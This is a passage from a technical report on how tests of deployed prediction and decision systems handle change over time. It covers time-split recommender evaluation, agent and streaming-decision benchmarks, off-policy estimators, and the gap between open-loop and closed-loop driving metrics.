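|---|---|---|
| One random item after the cut-off | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| The last item after the cut-off | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Each user's last item, with no common cut-off (leave-one-out) | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| The first item after the cut-off | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| All items after the cut-off, as one set | 0.43 | 0.53 |

Both measures equal 1 when two tests produce the same ranking. Kendall's is easier to interpret because it depends on how many pairs of models swap places. A value of 0.71 means leave-one-out reverses the order of about one pair in seven, while 0.91 means about one in twenty-two.

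A cut-off date alone doesn't guarantee a good test. Testing on the first item after the cut-off gives a worse ranking than leave-one-out, apparently because that item tends to open a new session. Predicting what someone chooses after a break is a different task from predicting the next item in a session. On the music service Zvuk, the median gap before the first item after the cut-off was four days, compared with 14 seconds between items in general.

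The correlations may also make leave-one-out look worse than it is for choosing a model, since they include many poorly tuned settings. When Gusak and colleagues compared only the best version of each model, leave-one-out ranked the models in nearly the same order as the realistic test. Tests that predicted the first item or all items at once produced larger reversals in the rankings. On one set of film ratings, the model SASRec+ came first in the realistic test and last in the test on all items.

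Testing after a common date has drawbacks too. With the last tenth of interactions held back, only 10% to 44% of users remained in the test, depending on the dataset. Holding back recent data for validation also hurt the models' performance, as it did in Cai and Ye's study. On beauty product reviews, adding the validation data back and retraining raised one model's score from 0.022 to 0.040.

### Agents that meet a new rule halfway

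In the tests described so far, the change is spread over months or years. Language model agents, which use tools to take a series of actions, can face a change in the middle of a single task. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 256 episodes set in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. In each episode, the agent handles 12 batches of eight cases. For each case, it sees eight figures and chooses one of four actions, ordered from mildest to strongest. A hidden rule based on only some of the figures determines the best action.

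After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without notice. A new figure replaces one that used to matter, and another starts to count in the opposite direction. The agent acts on each batch before learning how well it did, as in prequential evaluation. Before each batch, it may also invent up to 16 cases and see how well each action would do on them. By default, its record keeps only the scores from old batches, so the agent has to collect any evidence it needs about the rule.

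Random choices score 0 on average and perfect ones score 100, with partial credit for actions that are nearly best. Of the eight models tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash did best with 67.3, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 61.9 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with 52.9. The other five scored between 8 and 38. Wang and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model, so 67.3 may not be the highest score a 2026 model could get.

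Six models did clearly better than chance before the change. In the first batch after it, their scores fell by an average of 26.9 points. In the last two batches, they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. Wang and colleagues also asked the agents to describe the rule before and after the change, and the two descriptions were identical in 36.3% of comparable episodes.

Wang and colleagues wrote the rules themselves, so they could also run the test without a change, which is impossible with a real recession. Removing the change raised scores by about 6 points on average, and by 14.7 for DeepSeek. The eight models averaged 37 in the main test, so the change explains only a small part of their shortfall. Most of the difficulty was in finding the rule. Leaving old batches visible raised the average by 9.4 points, but forcing agents to try more cases of their own lowered it by 2,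 which suggests that they chose uninformative cases.

### Right answers that come too late

An agent may also judge a situation correctly and still act wrongly, because the situation has changed by the time it answers. *StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a call centre that must stop recording while a customer reads out card details. An ordinary test compares each answer with the situation the agent saw. *StreamDecisionBench* instead measures in-force accuracy, the share of time during which the decision in effect is correct.

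They wrote eight scenarios in four areas: debugging software, assembling a product, handling a support call and controlling a presentation by voice. Each scenario has 60 successive states, which makes 480 in total, and written rules that determine the right decision in every state. A decision stays in force until a newer one arrives. In-force accuracy A then breaks down as

A = O × U + λ

O is the share of time in which the decision in force rests on a state that still calls for the same decision. U is how often the model's decision is right during that time, and λ covers wrong answers that become right by luck. For a model that never misjudges and always takes L seconds to answer, A equals O. If the scenario lasts T seconds and the right decision goes through k stretches, each longer than L, then

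O = 1 − kL/T

The model is right 83% of the time with ten stretches in 120 seconds and a delay of two seconds, but only 67% of the time when the same events unfold in 60 seconds.

GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort was almost such a model. It gave the right decision for 99.9% of the states, but its in-force accuracy was only 49.5%, averaged over intervals of half a second to eight seconds between states. Jev, a commercial model built for quick decisions, answered in about a quarter of a second. It was right for only 62.4% of the states, but its in-force accuracy was 58.5%. The best system, with an in-force accuracy of 69.5%, used a fast model from Perplexity to answer first and Astra to correct it.

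These rankings depend on the speed of events, which Lin and Wang had to choose. With eight seconds between states, Astra had the highest accuracy of the single models in their main comparison, at 87.5%. The overall average gives extra weight to short intervals. If every second of interval length counted equally, Astra would rank above Jev. To use the ranking, a company would need to know how fast its own situations change.

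### The same future for every system

Lin and Wang recorded each model separately and then worked out what would have happened if one had corrected the other, rather than running the combined system live. They could do this because their scenarios are open-loop, meaning that all the evidence follows a script whatever the model decides. They point out that in a closed-loop version, advice to rerun a software test would produce a new test result, and a wrong decision could affect everything after it.

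The other tests in time order share this limit. In AdaExploreBench, agents can choose what to find out about the hidden rule, but the rule changes on the same schedule for every agent. Records of old loans and film ratings may reflect an earlier lender's or website's decisions, but those effects are the same for every new model tested on them. All recorded or scripted change is therefore outside shift for the system under test, and the test leaves out any self-caused shift.

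The example of loan sizes shows how this can make a ranking wrong. Suppose the lender has offered loans of 4/3 for years, and a mild recession now lowers the average health of businesses by 0.1, from 1.33 to 1.23. On records from the recession, a loan of 4/3 has a loss of −0.76 and a loan of 2 has a loss of −0.47, so the present policy looks better. But if the lender had offered loans of 2, businesses would have grown more and their average health would have been 1.4 even in the recession. The loss would then have been −0.80, so the test ranks the loan sizes wrongly even though it accounts correctly for the recession.

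Prequential evaluation lets the model keep learning, but it does not solve this problem. When researchers replay old loans, the model learns even from loans it would have refused, although it would never see their outcomes in actual use.

### Twenty-two days at a parcel carrier

Records from a system already in use reflect the system's influence as well as outside changes. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that advised auditors at a large Chinese logistics carrier for 22 days, over 3,349 cases. The auditors approve or reject appeals about who is liable for damaged parcels. A language model and human experts had turned the auditors' habits into rules, which the system applied as ordinary program code.

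Zha and colleagues scored the final rules on three sets of cases. The table compares the rules with a policy that approves every appeal. The last column gives the F1 score for rejections, which is high only if the system finds most of the appeals that auditors rejected and raises few false alarms.

| Cases | Accuracy of the rules | Accuracy of always approving | F1 for rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
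| Training set, 30 March | 79.6% | 74.6% | 0.50 |
| Held-out set, 31 March | 77.3% | 76.6% | 0.38 |
| Recent week, 16 April | 76.8% | 74.6% | 0.43 |

Accuracy falls a little from the training set to the recent week, but the margins of error overlap. The team also studied the recent week's cases while writing new rules, which raised accuracy on that week from 75.1% to 76.8%, so it is not a clean test of drift. The team did not use the held-out set this way, but that set dates from just before the 22 days, so it can't show what changed during them. On the held-out set, the rules beat automatic approval by only 0.7 points.

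Drift can also widen the gap between two designs. Zha and colleagues sent cases that the rules could not settle to a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, instead of approving them by default. This lowered accuracy by 1.0 point on the training set, 2.9 on the held-out set and 4.3 on the recent week. A test on the training set alone would have made the two designs look almost equal. More of the recent cases fell outside the rules, and the language model rejected too many of the cases it received.

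The team also nearly misread its own progress because it had scored successive versions on different sets of cases. Scores seemed to fall from 81.1% to 77.3%, but the fall disappeared when the team scored every version on the same set.

The answers that Zha and colleagues treat as correct may depend partly on the system, because they are the decisions of auditors who saw its recommendation before deciding. If some auditors simply went along with the recommendation, the accuracy figures are too high by an unknown amount. Zha and colleagues call this their most important caveat for anyone who evaluates a system this way, and propose having auditors decide a sample of cases without seeing the recommendation.

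## Can records of past decisions show how a different system would do?

If a website's old policy sometimes made the choice that a new policy would make, the outcomes of those choices are evidence about the new policy. Off-policy evaluation uses data logged under one policy to estimate how another would have performed, without exposing anyone to an untried system. It also reduces the need for live tests, which are scarce. Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond IPS* that large advertising systems can try only a few candidates on real users at once, so engineers use past data to choose which ones.

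### Giving rare choices more weight

Suppose a site shows each of 1,000 users one of two articles at random, A with 80% probability and B with 20%. Of the 800 users who see A, 80 click, and of the 200 who see B, 40 click. To estimate what would happen if the site always showed B, we can count each user who saw B five times, because only one in five users saw it. The 40 clicks then count as 40 / 0.2 = 200, so the estimated click rate is 200 / 1,000 = 20%. The same calculation for A gives (80 / 0.8) / 1,000 = 10%.

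In general, let x_i be what the system knew in case i, a_i the action it took and r_i the reward, here 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Let p_old(a | x) and p_new(a | x) be the probabilities, or propensities, with which the two policies take action a. The inverse propensity estimate of the new policy's average reward is

V_IPS = (1/n) Σ [p_new(a_i | x_i) / p_old(a_i | x_i)] r_i

Dividing 40 clicks by 200 showings would also have given 20%. The weights matter when the old policy showed B to some users more often than others. Suppose half of the users are regulars, who saw B 30% of the time, and half are newcomers, who saw it 10% of the time. If the regulars clicked 36 times and the newcomers 4 times, B's raw click rate over the 200 showings is still 20%, but the estimate is (36/0.3 + 4/0.1) / 1,000 = 16%. This is the right estimate of B's click rate if everyone saw it, because newcomers make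 up half of the users and seldom click on it.

Reweighting past decisions requires that the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new policy might take in the same situation. Formally, p_old(a | x) must be above zero wherever p_new(a | x) is. A lender that refused everyone below a cutoff has selective labels, because it has repayment outcomes only for applicants it approved. It has no outcomes to reweight for a new policy that would lend below the cutoff.

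A tiny chance meets the condition but gives a poor estimate. In the first example, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is about 3 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 14% to 26%, above the old policy's 12%. If the site had shown B only 1% of the time, the standard error would be about 14 points, too large to base any decision on the log.

### Combining the weights with a model

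Another approach, the direct method, fits a model to the log that predicts the reward of each action, then averages the predictions for the actions the new policy would take. This usually gives a steadier estimate, but the model may be wrong, especially about actions the old policy rarely took. The doubly robust estimator uses the logged rewards to correct the model:

V_DR = (1/n) Σ { r̂(x_i, new) + [p_new(a_i | x_i) / p_old(a_i | x_i)] (r_i − r̂(x_i, a_i)) }

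Here r̂(x, a) is the predicted reward of action a, and r̂(x, new) is the average prediction over the new policy's actions.

Suppose the model predicts a click rate of 15% for B. That is 30 clicks from the 200 showings, ten fewer than the log contains. Those ten count as 50, which raises the estimate by 5 points to 20%. Now suppose the model correctly predicts 20%, but the site has recorded B's probability as 25% instead of 20%. The inverse propensity estimate falls to 16%, while the doubly robust estimate stays at 20% because there is no model error to reweight. With both mistakes, the doubly robust estimate is 19%. In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) show that the estimator is unbiased if either the model or the probabilities are accurate, and warn that in practice often neither is.

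### When users tire of what works

Dudík and colleagues also assume that the chance of a reward, given the situation and the action, doesn't change over time. But suppose users tire of B, so that its click rate starts at 20% and falls by a tenth with each showing. By the eighth showing the rate is 9.6%, and from then on B does worse than A, whose rate stays at 10%. A log that contains only first showings would look the same whether or not users tire, so no estimator can detect the decline from it.

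Over 30 visits, always showing B would get about 1.9 clicks per user, always showing A would get 3.0, and showing B seven times before switching to A would get 3.3. The estimate of 20% is correct for the first visit, but relying on it would lead to always showing B, the worst of the three policies.

Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, try to predict changes that a system's own decisions cause. Their example is a robot that earns 8 a day by walking or 10 by running, but running wears out its motors and lowers later earnings from both. A method that attributes the decline to outside causes will choose running every day, because running always earns more that day. If the robot mostly ran during the logged period, even the estimates of what walking would have earned fall over time, although a robot that walked would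 not have worn out.

Their method, OPEN, therefore estimates what the new policy would have earned in each past period, and then how those earnings would have changed from one period to the next if the new policy had been in use. It extrapolates that change into the future. This works only if the way performance responds to actions stays fixed and past performance is enough to predict it. OPEN often did better than earlier methods in simulated tests, but it still could not extrapolate from a log in which B never appears twice.

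### Why long sequences are hard

A log that follows users over many visits can reveal tiredness. The evaluator treats each user's whole history as one case and multiplies the probability ratios. In the form given by *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the weight after t decisions is

w_t = Π p_new(a_j | h_j) / p_old(a_j | h_j), for j from 1 to t

where h_j is everything that happened before decision j.

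These products soon become extreme. To test the policy of always showing B, the site needs users who happened to see B every time. Of 1,000 users, about 200 saw it on the first visit, 40 on the first two and 8 on the first three, and their weights are 5, 25 and 125. B takes eight visits to fall behind A, and only one user in 390,625 would see B on all eight.

The problem remains even when the policies are similar. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the new one chooses the first 60% of the time. The squared ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's averages 0.6²/0.5 + 0.4²/0.5 = 1.04 per decision. Over 100 decisions this grows to 1.04¹⁰⁰, or about 50, so 1,000 logged histories give only about as much information as 20 from the new policy itself. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2021) note in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation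 for Reinforcement Learning* that no unbiased estimator can avoid this exponential growth.

Extra assumptions can reduce the variance. If B's click rate depends only on how often a user has already seen B, the showings need not be consecutive, and an average user sees B for the eighth time after 40 visits. Fitted Q evaluation assumes that a model can learn the value of each situation. It repeatedly fits the model to the current reward plus the predicted value of continuing with the new policy. This avoids the long products, but errors in the model can build up.

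### What happened when researchers tested the estimators

To test an estimator, researchers need to know the new policy's true performance, and *Meta Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) reports that few logged datasets provide it. In a simulator, researchers can run the new policy and measure its performance directly. Voloshin and colleagues built the Caltech OPE Benchmarking Suite from eight artificial environments, ranging from small graphs to an Atari racing game with 1,000 steps. They ran each new policy 10,000 times to find its value and compared 33 estimators.

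No estimator was consistently the best. The most reliable one, a hybrid of fitted Q evaluation and weighting called MAGIC, came within 10% of the best result in only 30% of conditions. Fitted Q evaluation alone did so in 23.7%. Doubly robust methods sometimes did worse than simple direct ones, for example when the old policy's probabilities were unknown. In the racing game, no direct method was convincingly better than using the average reward in the old data as the estimate.

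The difference between the policies could matter more than the length of the task. Voloshin and colleagues found that, starting from short tasks and similar policies, longer tasks made estimates about 10 times less accurate, while a comparable increase in the difference between policies made them 100 times less accurate. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) similarly reports that on another benchmark, DOPE, no estimator was reliable across all tasks and estimates improved when the two policies were similar.

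*Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) describes Open Bandit, the best-known test based on real users. For seven days in 2019, the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN randomly picked one of two policies to make each recommendation. One policy showed random items, and the other favoured items that had received clicks. The site logged about 26 million recommendations, along with the probability that the policy would choose each one. Researchers can therefore estimate one policy's click rate from the other's log and compare the estimate with the rate the site observed.

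The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, in Saito and colleagues' estimates of the random policy's click rate on the campaign covering all items. The true rate was 0.35%, compared with 0.50% for the other policy.

| Estimator | 10,000 records | 300,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity | 0.190 | 0.049 |
| Direct method | 0.080 | 0.103 |
| Doubly robust | 0.120 | 0.048 |
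| Doubly robust with large weights reduced | 0.077 | 0.032 |

With 10,000 records, the inverse propensity estimate's typical error was larger than the difference between the policies. The best estimator also changed with the amount of data. On the campaigns for men's and women's items, the direct method was best with 10,000 records, and the version with reduced weights was best with 300,000. A company that doesn't know the policies' true performance would struggle to choose between the estimators.

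Open Bandit covers only two policies, and it can't test for self-caused shift. The site picked a policy separately for each recommendation, so the same user could see recommendations from both, and any tiredness caused by one policy would have affected the results of the other.

### Guessing the old probabilities

Many organisations never recorded how likely their system was to choose each action, so they have to estimate these probabilities from the log. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, measured how this affects the evaluation of policies that give a treatment, such as a discount, to a fixed share of people. The benchmark covers six estimators and five datasets, and an estimator fails in a given condition if its estimate is typically off by more than 10%. Inverse propensity estimates failed in 6.3% of conditions with exact probabilities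 and in 37% to 63% with estimated ones. Doubly robust estimates barely changed, because the outcome model compensated for errors in the probabilities.

Li also tested a common warning sign, the effective sample size (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each record's weight. A low value should signal an unreliable estimate. For always showing B, it is 200 in the first example and 150 in the one with regulars and newcomers. With exact probabilities, failed estimates had a lower effective sample size than sound ones 85% of the time. When Li gave everyone the same estimated probability, the figure fell to 5%, so failed estimates usually looked safer than sound ones. Even with exact probabilities, the measure was little help in deciding which of several candidates to trust within a single log.

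Li generated all the logs artificially, using an old policy whose probabilities were hard to recover, so the failure rates of 37% to 63% come from a difficult case. But every action in these logs had a probability of at least 2%, and real logs can be harder to use because they include less likely actions.

At Meta, an advert passes through several models, an auction and business rules before anyone sees it, which leaves no clear probability to estimate. Malmir and colleagues therefore rely on a model of clicks. They train a second model to recognise which policy an advert came from and use its output to give more weight to logged adverts that resemble the candidates' choices. If too many of a candidate's choices resemble nothing in the log, they send that candidate to a live test. On production data, the weighted model combined with a doubly robust correction picked the best candidate most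 often. But they assume that a given advert has the same chance of a click under every policy, which would not hold if users tire of adverts.

### Learning what a prediction did

A log may also show how much a prediction changed the outcome it was predicting, as when a borrower is charged a high interest rate because of a predicted default, and the rate causes the default. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proposes fitting a model that takes the person's features and the recorded prediction as inputs. The model could then estimate the outcome under a different prediction.

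Records of past decisions cannot, in general, show how a different system would do, because most systems calculate the prediction directly from the features. Suppose x measures a borrower's debts, the lender's score is ŷ = 0.5x, and the later loss is x + 0.4ŷ, which equals 1.2x. The records fit equally well with a loss of 1.2x that the score does not affect and with a loss of 2.4ŷ that depends only on the score. If the lender changes its score to ŷ = x, the true loss becomes 1.4x, but the two explanations give 1.2x and 2.4x.

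Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the effect can be learned under any one of three conditions:

- The prediction includes some randomness, so similar borrowers receive different scores. The log then supports conclusions about any new model whose scores had some chance of occurring for the same borrowers.
- The prediction depends on the features in a more complicated way than the outcome otherwise does. If the score is 0.5x + 0.1x² and debts affect losses only in a straight line, any curve in the losses must come from the score. The loss is then 1.2x + 0.04x², and 0.04 / 0.1 gives the correct effect of 0.4.
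- The prediction takes only a few values, such as "low risk" and "high risk", while the features affect the outcome smoothly. A jump in defaults at the boundary then shows the effect of the label.

The second and third conditions also require that the effects of the features and the prediction add together. If a high rate hurts poor borrowers more than rich ones, a jump at the boundary shows the rate's effect only for borrowers near it. All three results assume that predictions don't change people's features and that one person's prediction doesn't affect anyone else, so they don't cover applicants who open extra credit lines to get a better prediction or neighbours who stop applying because of someone else's.

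In experiments on census data to which the researchers had added an effect, including the prediction as an input made the results worse when none of the conditions held. When any one of them held, the model did about as well as one trained on data from the new system. Even a little randomness was enough, but lenders may find it hard to provide. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that regulation is an obstacle to setting interest rates at random.

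### What to log

A deployer can't recover most of this information later, so it should record the following for each decision:

- what the system knew at the time, including how often the person had already met each action
- the available actions, the one taken and the probability of each
- the prediction itself, as well as the decision that followed from it
- any later step that changed the action, such as an auction or a human override
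- the outcome and its date, or the fact that nobody observed it

It should also keep each version of the policy. ZOZOTOWN's team calculated its probabilities by running simulations with the saved settings of its policy.

Good records don't help if the old policy always took the same action in the same situation, so the deployer also needs to choose some actions at random. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) studies how to distribute that randomness. In its simulation, the new policy chose among the ten best of 10,000 items. A log of 1,000 recommendations drawn from the ten items that looked best on noisy estimates was as accurate as a log of 100,000 drawn from all items, because the larger log rarely included an item the new policy might choose. But the smaller log can't evaluate a policy that prefers other items. Douglas and colleagues show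 that if a deployer knows neither its future policies nor which actions work, giving every action equal probability protects best against the worst case.

Randomising each visit separately produces few long runs of the same action. To learn whether users tire of B, the site could choose some users at random and show them B on every visit for a month, which amounts to a live experiment.

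## Do scores on recordings predict performance in the loop? The evidence from driving

A lender can rarely check whether a test on old loans picked the right model, because it would have to use several models and wait for the results. Driving researchers can check this in simulation. They have scored the same systems on recordings and in simulators where the car goes wherever the system steers it, so they can measure how well the two sets of scores agree.

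### How a small error grows

Most of these tests examine a planner, the part of a driving system that decides where the car should be over the next few seconds. An open-loop test replays a recorded human drive. At each moment the planner proposes a path, the tester measures how far it is from the path the human took, and the recording continues regardless. In a closed-loop test, a controller turns the proposed path into steering and braking, the simulator calculates where the car ends up, and the planner proposes its next path from there.

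Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second with a metre to spare on each side, and every second its planner turns it one degree too far to the left. In the open-loop test, each plan is 17 centimetres off after a second, and the next recorded frame puts the car back where the human driver was. In the closed-loop test, the errors accumulate, so the car is 17 centimetres off after one second, 52 after two and 105 after three, which is more than the metre it had to spare.

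Many planners are trained on few examples of how to steer back from this drift, because they learn by imitating human drivers, who seldom drift that far. Researchers call this build-up of errors "compounding error". It is a self-caused shift, since the car's own driving produces the unfamiliar situations.

### Good forecasts, bad driving

The benchmark nuPlan offers both kinds of test, using 1,282 hours of human driving from four cities. Its open-loop score depends on how closely the planner's path and heading match the human driver's (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, *Towards learning-based planning*, 2024). Its closed-loop score averages progress, comfort, respect for speed limits and safety margins, then multiplies the result by penalties, such as a zero for leaving the road.

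Each simulation lasts 15 seconds. The other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000 that sets a car's acceleration:

dv/dt = a [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car ahead, s* the safety margin, a the acceleration limit and δ a constant. The car speeds up on an open road and brakes if the gap falls below the margin. With a rule for choosing lanes, IDM can also serve as a planner.

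*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) tests several planners both ways on 1,118 scenarios. The table gives the planners' scores out of 100. The closed-loop test used IDM traffic.

| Planner | Type | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
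| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules plus a learned correction | 84 | 92 |

Across the first six planners, the rank correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores is −0.77, so choosing a planner by its open-loop score would have been worse than choosing at random. PDM-Open had the highest open-loop score, even though it receives only the centre line of its route and the car's own recent motion, with no information about other vehicles. In one scenario, IDM drove safely but lost open-loop points because it took a different lane from the human. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane, but its errors built up and it left the road.

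The hybrid planner shows that an open-loop score may have little to do with how well a car drives. Its rule-based part, PDM-Closed, combines five speeds with three sideways positions to generate 15 candidate paths, simulates each for four seconds, and picks the one that scores best on a measure much like nuPlan's own. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of the chosen path, so Dauner and colleagues let a learned model adjust the rest. The open-loop score doubled from 42 to 84, while the car drove exactly as before. When they let the model adjust the first two seconds as well, the closed-loop score fell from 92 to 58.

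An early version of the hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams. Each team's final score was the average of one open-loop and two closed-loop scores, and the winner scored 90. PDM-Closed alone would have scored about 76, well below the third-placed team's 85, although it drives as well as the hybrid.

### Four seconds as a compromise

The trouble with nuPlan's open-loop score may lie in what it measures, since a path can differ from the human's and still be safe. *NAVSIM* (2024) keeps the recordings but changes the measure. The planner sees one real camera frame and commits to a path for four seconds. A simple simulation then moves the car along that path while everyone else follows the recording, and the score is

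collision × road × (5 × progress + 5 × margin + 2 × comfort) / 12

where "collision" and "road" equal 1 if the car avoids collisions and stays on the road, and usually 0 if it doesn't. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) still classes this as an open-loop test, because the planner gets no feedback and the traffic doesn't react.

NAVSIM's developers also removed easy scenes. A car that kept its speed and direction scored 79% on ordinary recordings, against 91% for human drivers. On the filtered scenes, it scored 22% and human drivers scored 95%.

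In a comparison of 151 planners of five types, the NAVSIM score agreed more closely with nuPlan's closed-loop score than nuPlan's open-loop score did for every type. The agreement improved when the closed-loop runs lasted four seconds instead of 15, as expected if errors compound. It hardly changed when the other vehicles reacted to the car instead of repeating their recorded movements.

In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues present a second version of NAVSIM that tests recovery from small errors. They prepare artificial camera views from positions around where the human driver was after four seconds, up to two metres to either side. The planner plans once from the real frame and once from each artificial view. Views near the end of its first path count most, and the final score is the product of the two stages' scores. Across 83 planners, this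 score accounted for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for a single stage. Average distance from the human's path was almost unrelated to closed-loop scores.

Those 83 planners were variants of only five designs, and they received the exact positions of everything around them instead of camera images. The result is therefore weaker evidence about camera-based systems than one would expect from 83 planners.

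### What eight published methods can establish

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared camera-based systems in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, using others' published results. Their closed-loop test was Bench2Drive, which has 220 short routes in the game-like simulator CARLA. Its driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. Eight methods had usable scores on both benchmarks.

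| Method | NAVSIM: progress | NAVSIM: avoiding collisions | NAVSIM: overall | Bench2Drive: driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 78.8 | 97.8 | 83.4 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 78.7 | 98.3 | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 81.9 | 98.5 | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 81.8 | 98.1 | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 82.3 | 98.3 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 84.3 | 99.5 | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 88.6 | 98.5 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
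| DriveSuprim | 91.3 | 98.6 | 93.5 | 83.0 |

The overall NAVSIM score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score, and only three of the 28 pairs of methods changed order. The correlation was 0.83 for progress alone and 0.45 for collision avoidance. Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation for the older measure, distance from the human's path, among seven methods.

Eight methods are enough to rule out that the two benchmarks are unrelated, but not to show much more. The correlation of 0.90 has a rough 95% interval of 0.5 to 0.98. The intervals for progress (0.3 to 0.97) and collision avoidance (−0.4 to 0.9) overlap so much that the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance. All eight methods scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, so there is little difference to rank them by, and leaving out SafeDrive alone would raise the collision correlation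 from 0.45 to 0.67. A single model's driving score also varies by about five points between runs, more than the gap between several neighbours in the table.

The high correlation comes largely from the weaker methods. Both benchmarks rank the four methods with the lowest NAVSIM scores in the same order, but two of the six pairs among the top four are reversed. A developer would mostly be choosing among the top four.

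Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's fall from third place to fifth to excessive caution. A slightly slow car may miss a green light, wait through the red one and run out of time, which a four-second test can't capture. This explanation is plausible but unproven. They cite Bench2Drive's penalties for slow driving, but they also say the scores they compared come from a version of the protocol that reports speed separately.

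### Why a car that can plan a turn fails to make it

Newer simulators rebuild real streets from recorded drives and render what the car's cameras would see from any position. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested six released models on 269 turns from three of these simulators. Four of the models also had NAVSIM scores, and 86% to 95% of their plans for NAVSIM's turns succeeded under a strict rule. In the closed-loop simulators, the six models completed 36% of turns on average, even though the rule was more lenient. A replay of the human drives passed 88% to 100% of the turns.

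Gao and colleagues traced some of these failures to small errors in the car's direction. Inside a junction, one model's plans strayed more than a metre from the human's path in 2% to 3% of frames when it planned from the human's positions, but in 12% when it planned from its own. They also took 88 turns that three models had passed and rotated the car by four degrees at the entrance to the junction. Rotating it towards each model's weaker side made the models fail 22 of the turns. Moving the car five centimetres sideways caused one failure in 176 runs.

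They also tried the reverse, rotating each plan to cancel the car's heading error, typically by less than two degrees. This fixed 36 of 71 failed turns, while rotations of the same size in a random direction fixed three. The difference is strong evidence that small uncorrected errors cause many of the failures, though it doesn't explain why the models fail to correct them.

Gao and colleagues started with a lane-keeping model that passed 19% of turns in one simulator. Training on human drives raised this to 51%, and further training in the simulator, including on situations created by the model's own driving, raised it to 76%. Pushing the car off course and teaching it to return gave no further improvement on turns it drove unaided.

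### Closed-loop tests have faults too

In nuPlan's reactive test, the simulated traffic follows the same formula as the IDM planner, which Karnchanachari and colleagues concede may give that planner an unfair advantage. PDM-Closed, the planner with the best score, extends the same formula. But this overlap can't be the main reason that rules beat learned planners, because PDM-Closed scored 93 when the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. Those vehicles ignore the car being tested, though, which isn't realistic either.

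*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the IDM traffic with vehicles controlled by a model trained on real drives. On a set of hard scenarios, PDM-Closed's score fell from 75.2 to 67.3, while a learned planner called Diffusion-Planner rose from 68.8 to 75.7 and overtook it. On ordinary scenarios, PDM-Closed stayed ahead, 90.6 to 88.5. The new traffic may have its own bias in favour of Diffusion-Planner, since its model is from the same family, but a learned planner of a different kind gained even more on the hard scenarios.

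Bench2Drive has faults in its scoring and its controls. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that its comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still. The correlation between the two was 0.97 across eight models. The benchmark scores comfort second by second, so each second a car stands still counts as comfortable. Programming errors, including one that confused degrees with radians, made almost all actual driving count as uncomfortable. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected the errors and scored comfort by distance travelled, the correlation fell to 0.06.

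Bench2Drive's default controller can also replace a model's steering with an angle towards a point on the route. In some scenarios it replaced the steering in more than half of all frames, which hides errors that a closed-loop test should reveal. On a ten-route subset, removing this help cut UniAD's driving score from 53.4 to 19.8, but the score of another model, VAD, stayed at about 52. Under the default controller, a car that ignored its sensors and drove towards the route point at a constant speed scored 48.6, almost as much as either model.

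The benchmark also placed the route point much further ahead than in the training data, at a median of 65 metres for UniAD instead of 5. Correcting this raised UniAD's score to 26.1 and VAD's to 59.3. These faults don't overturn the correlation of 0.90, because UniAD was already last of the eight methods, so a lower score doesn't change the ranking. The audit covered only one of the other seven, SparseDriveV2, which doesn't use the default controller.

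Even a sound simulator may favour the systems that developers built with it. For five models in the tests by Gao and colleagues, the developers had trained on or reported results for one of the three simulators. These models passed 64% of turns in that simulator and 36% in the other two.

### What a lender can take from this

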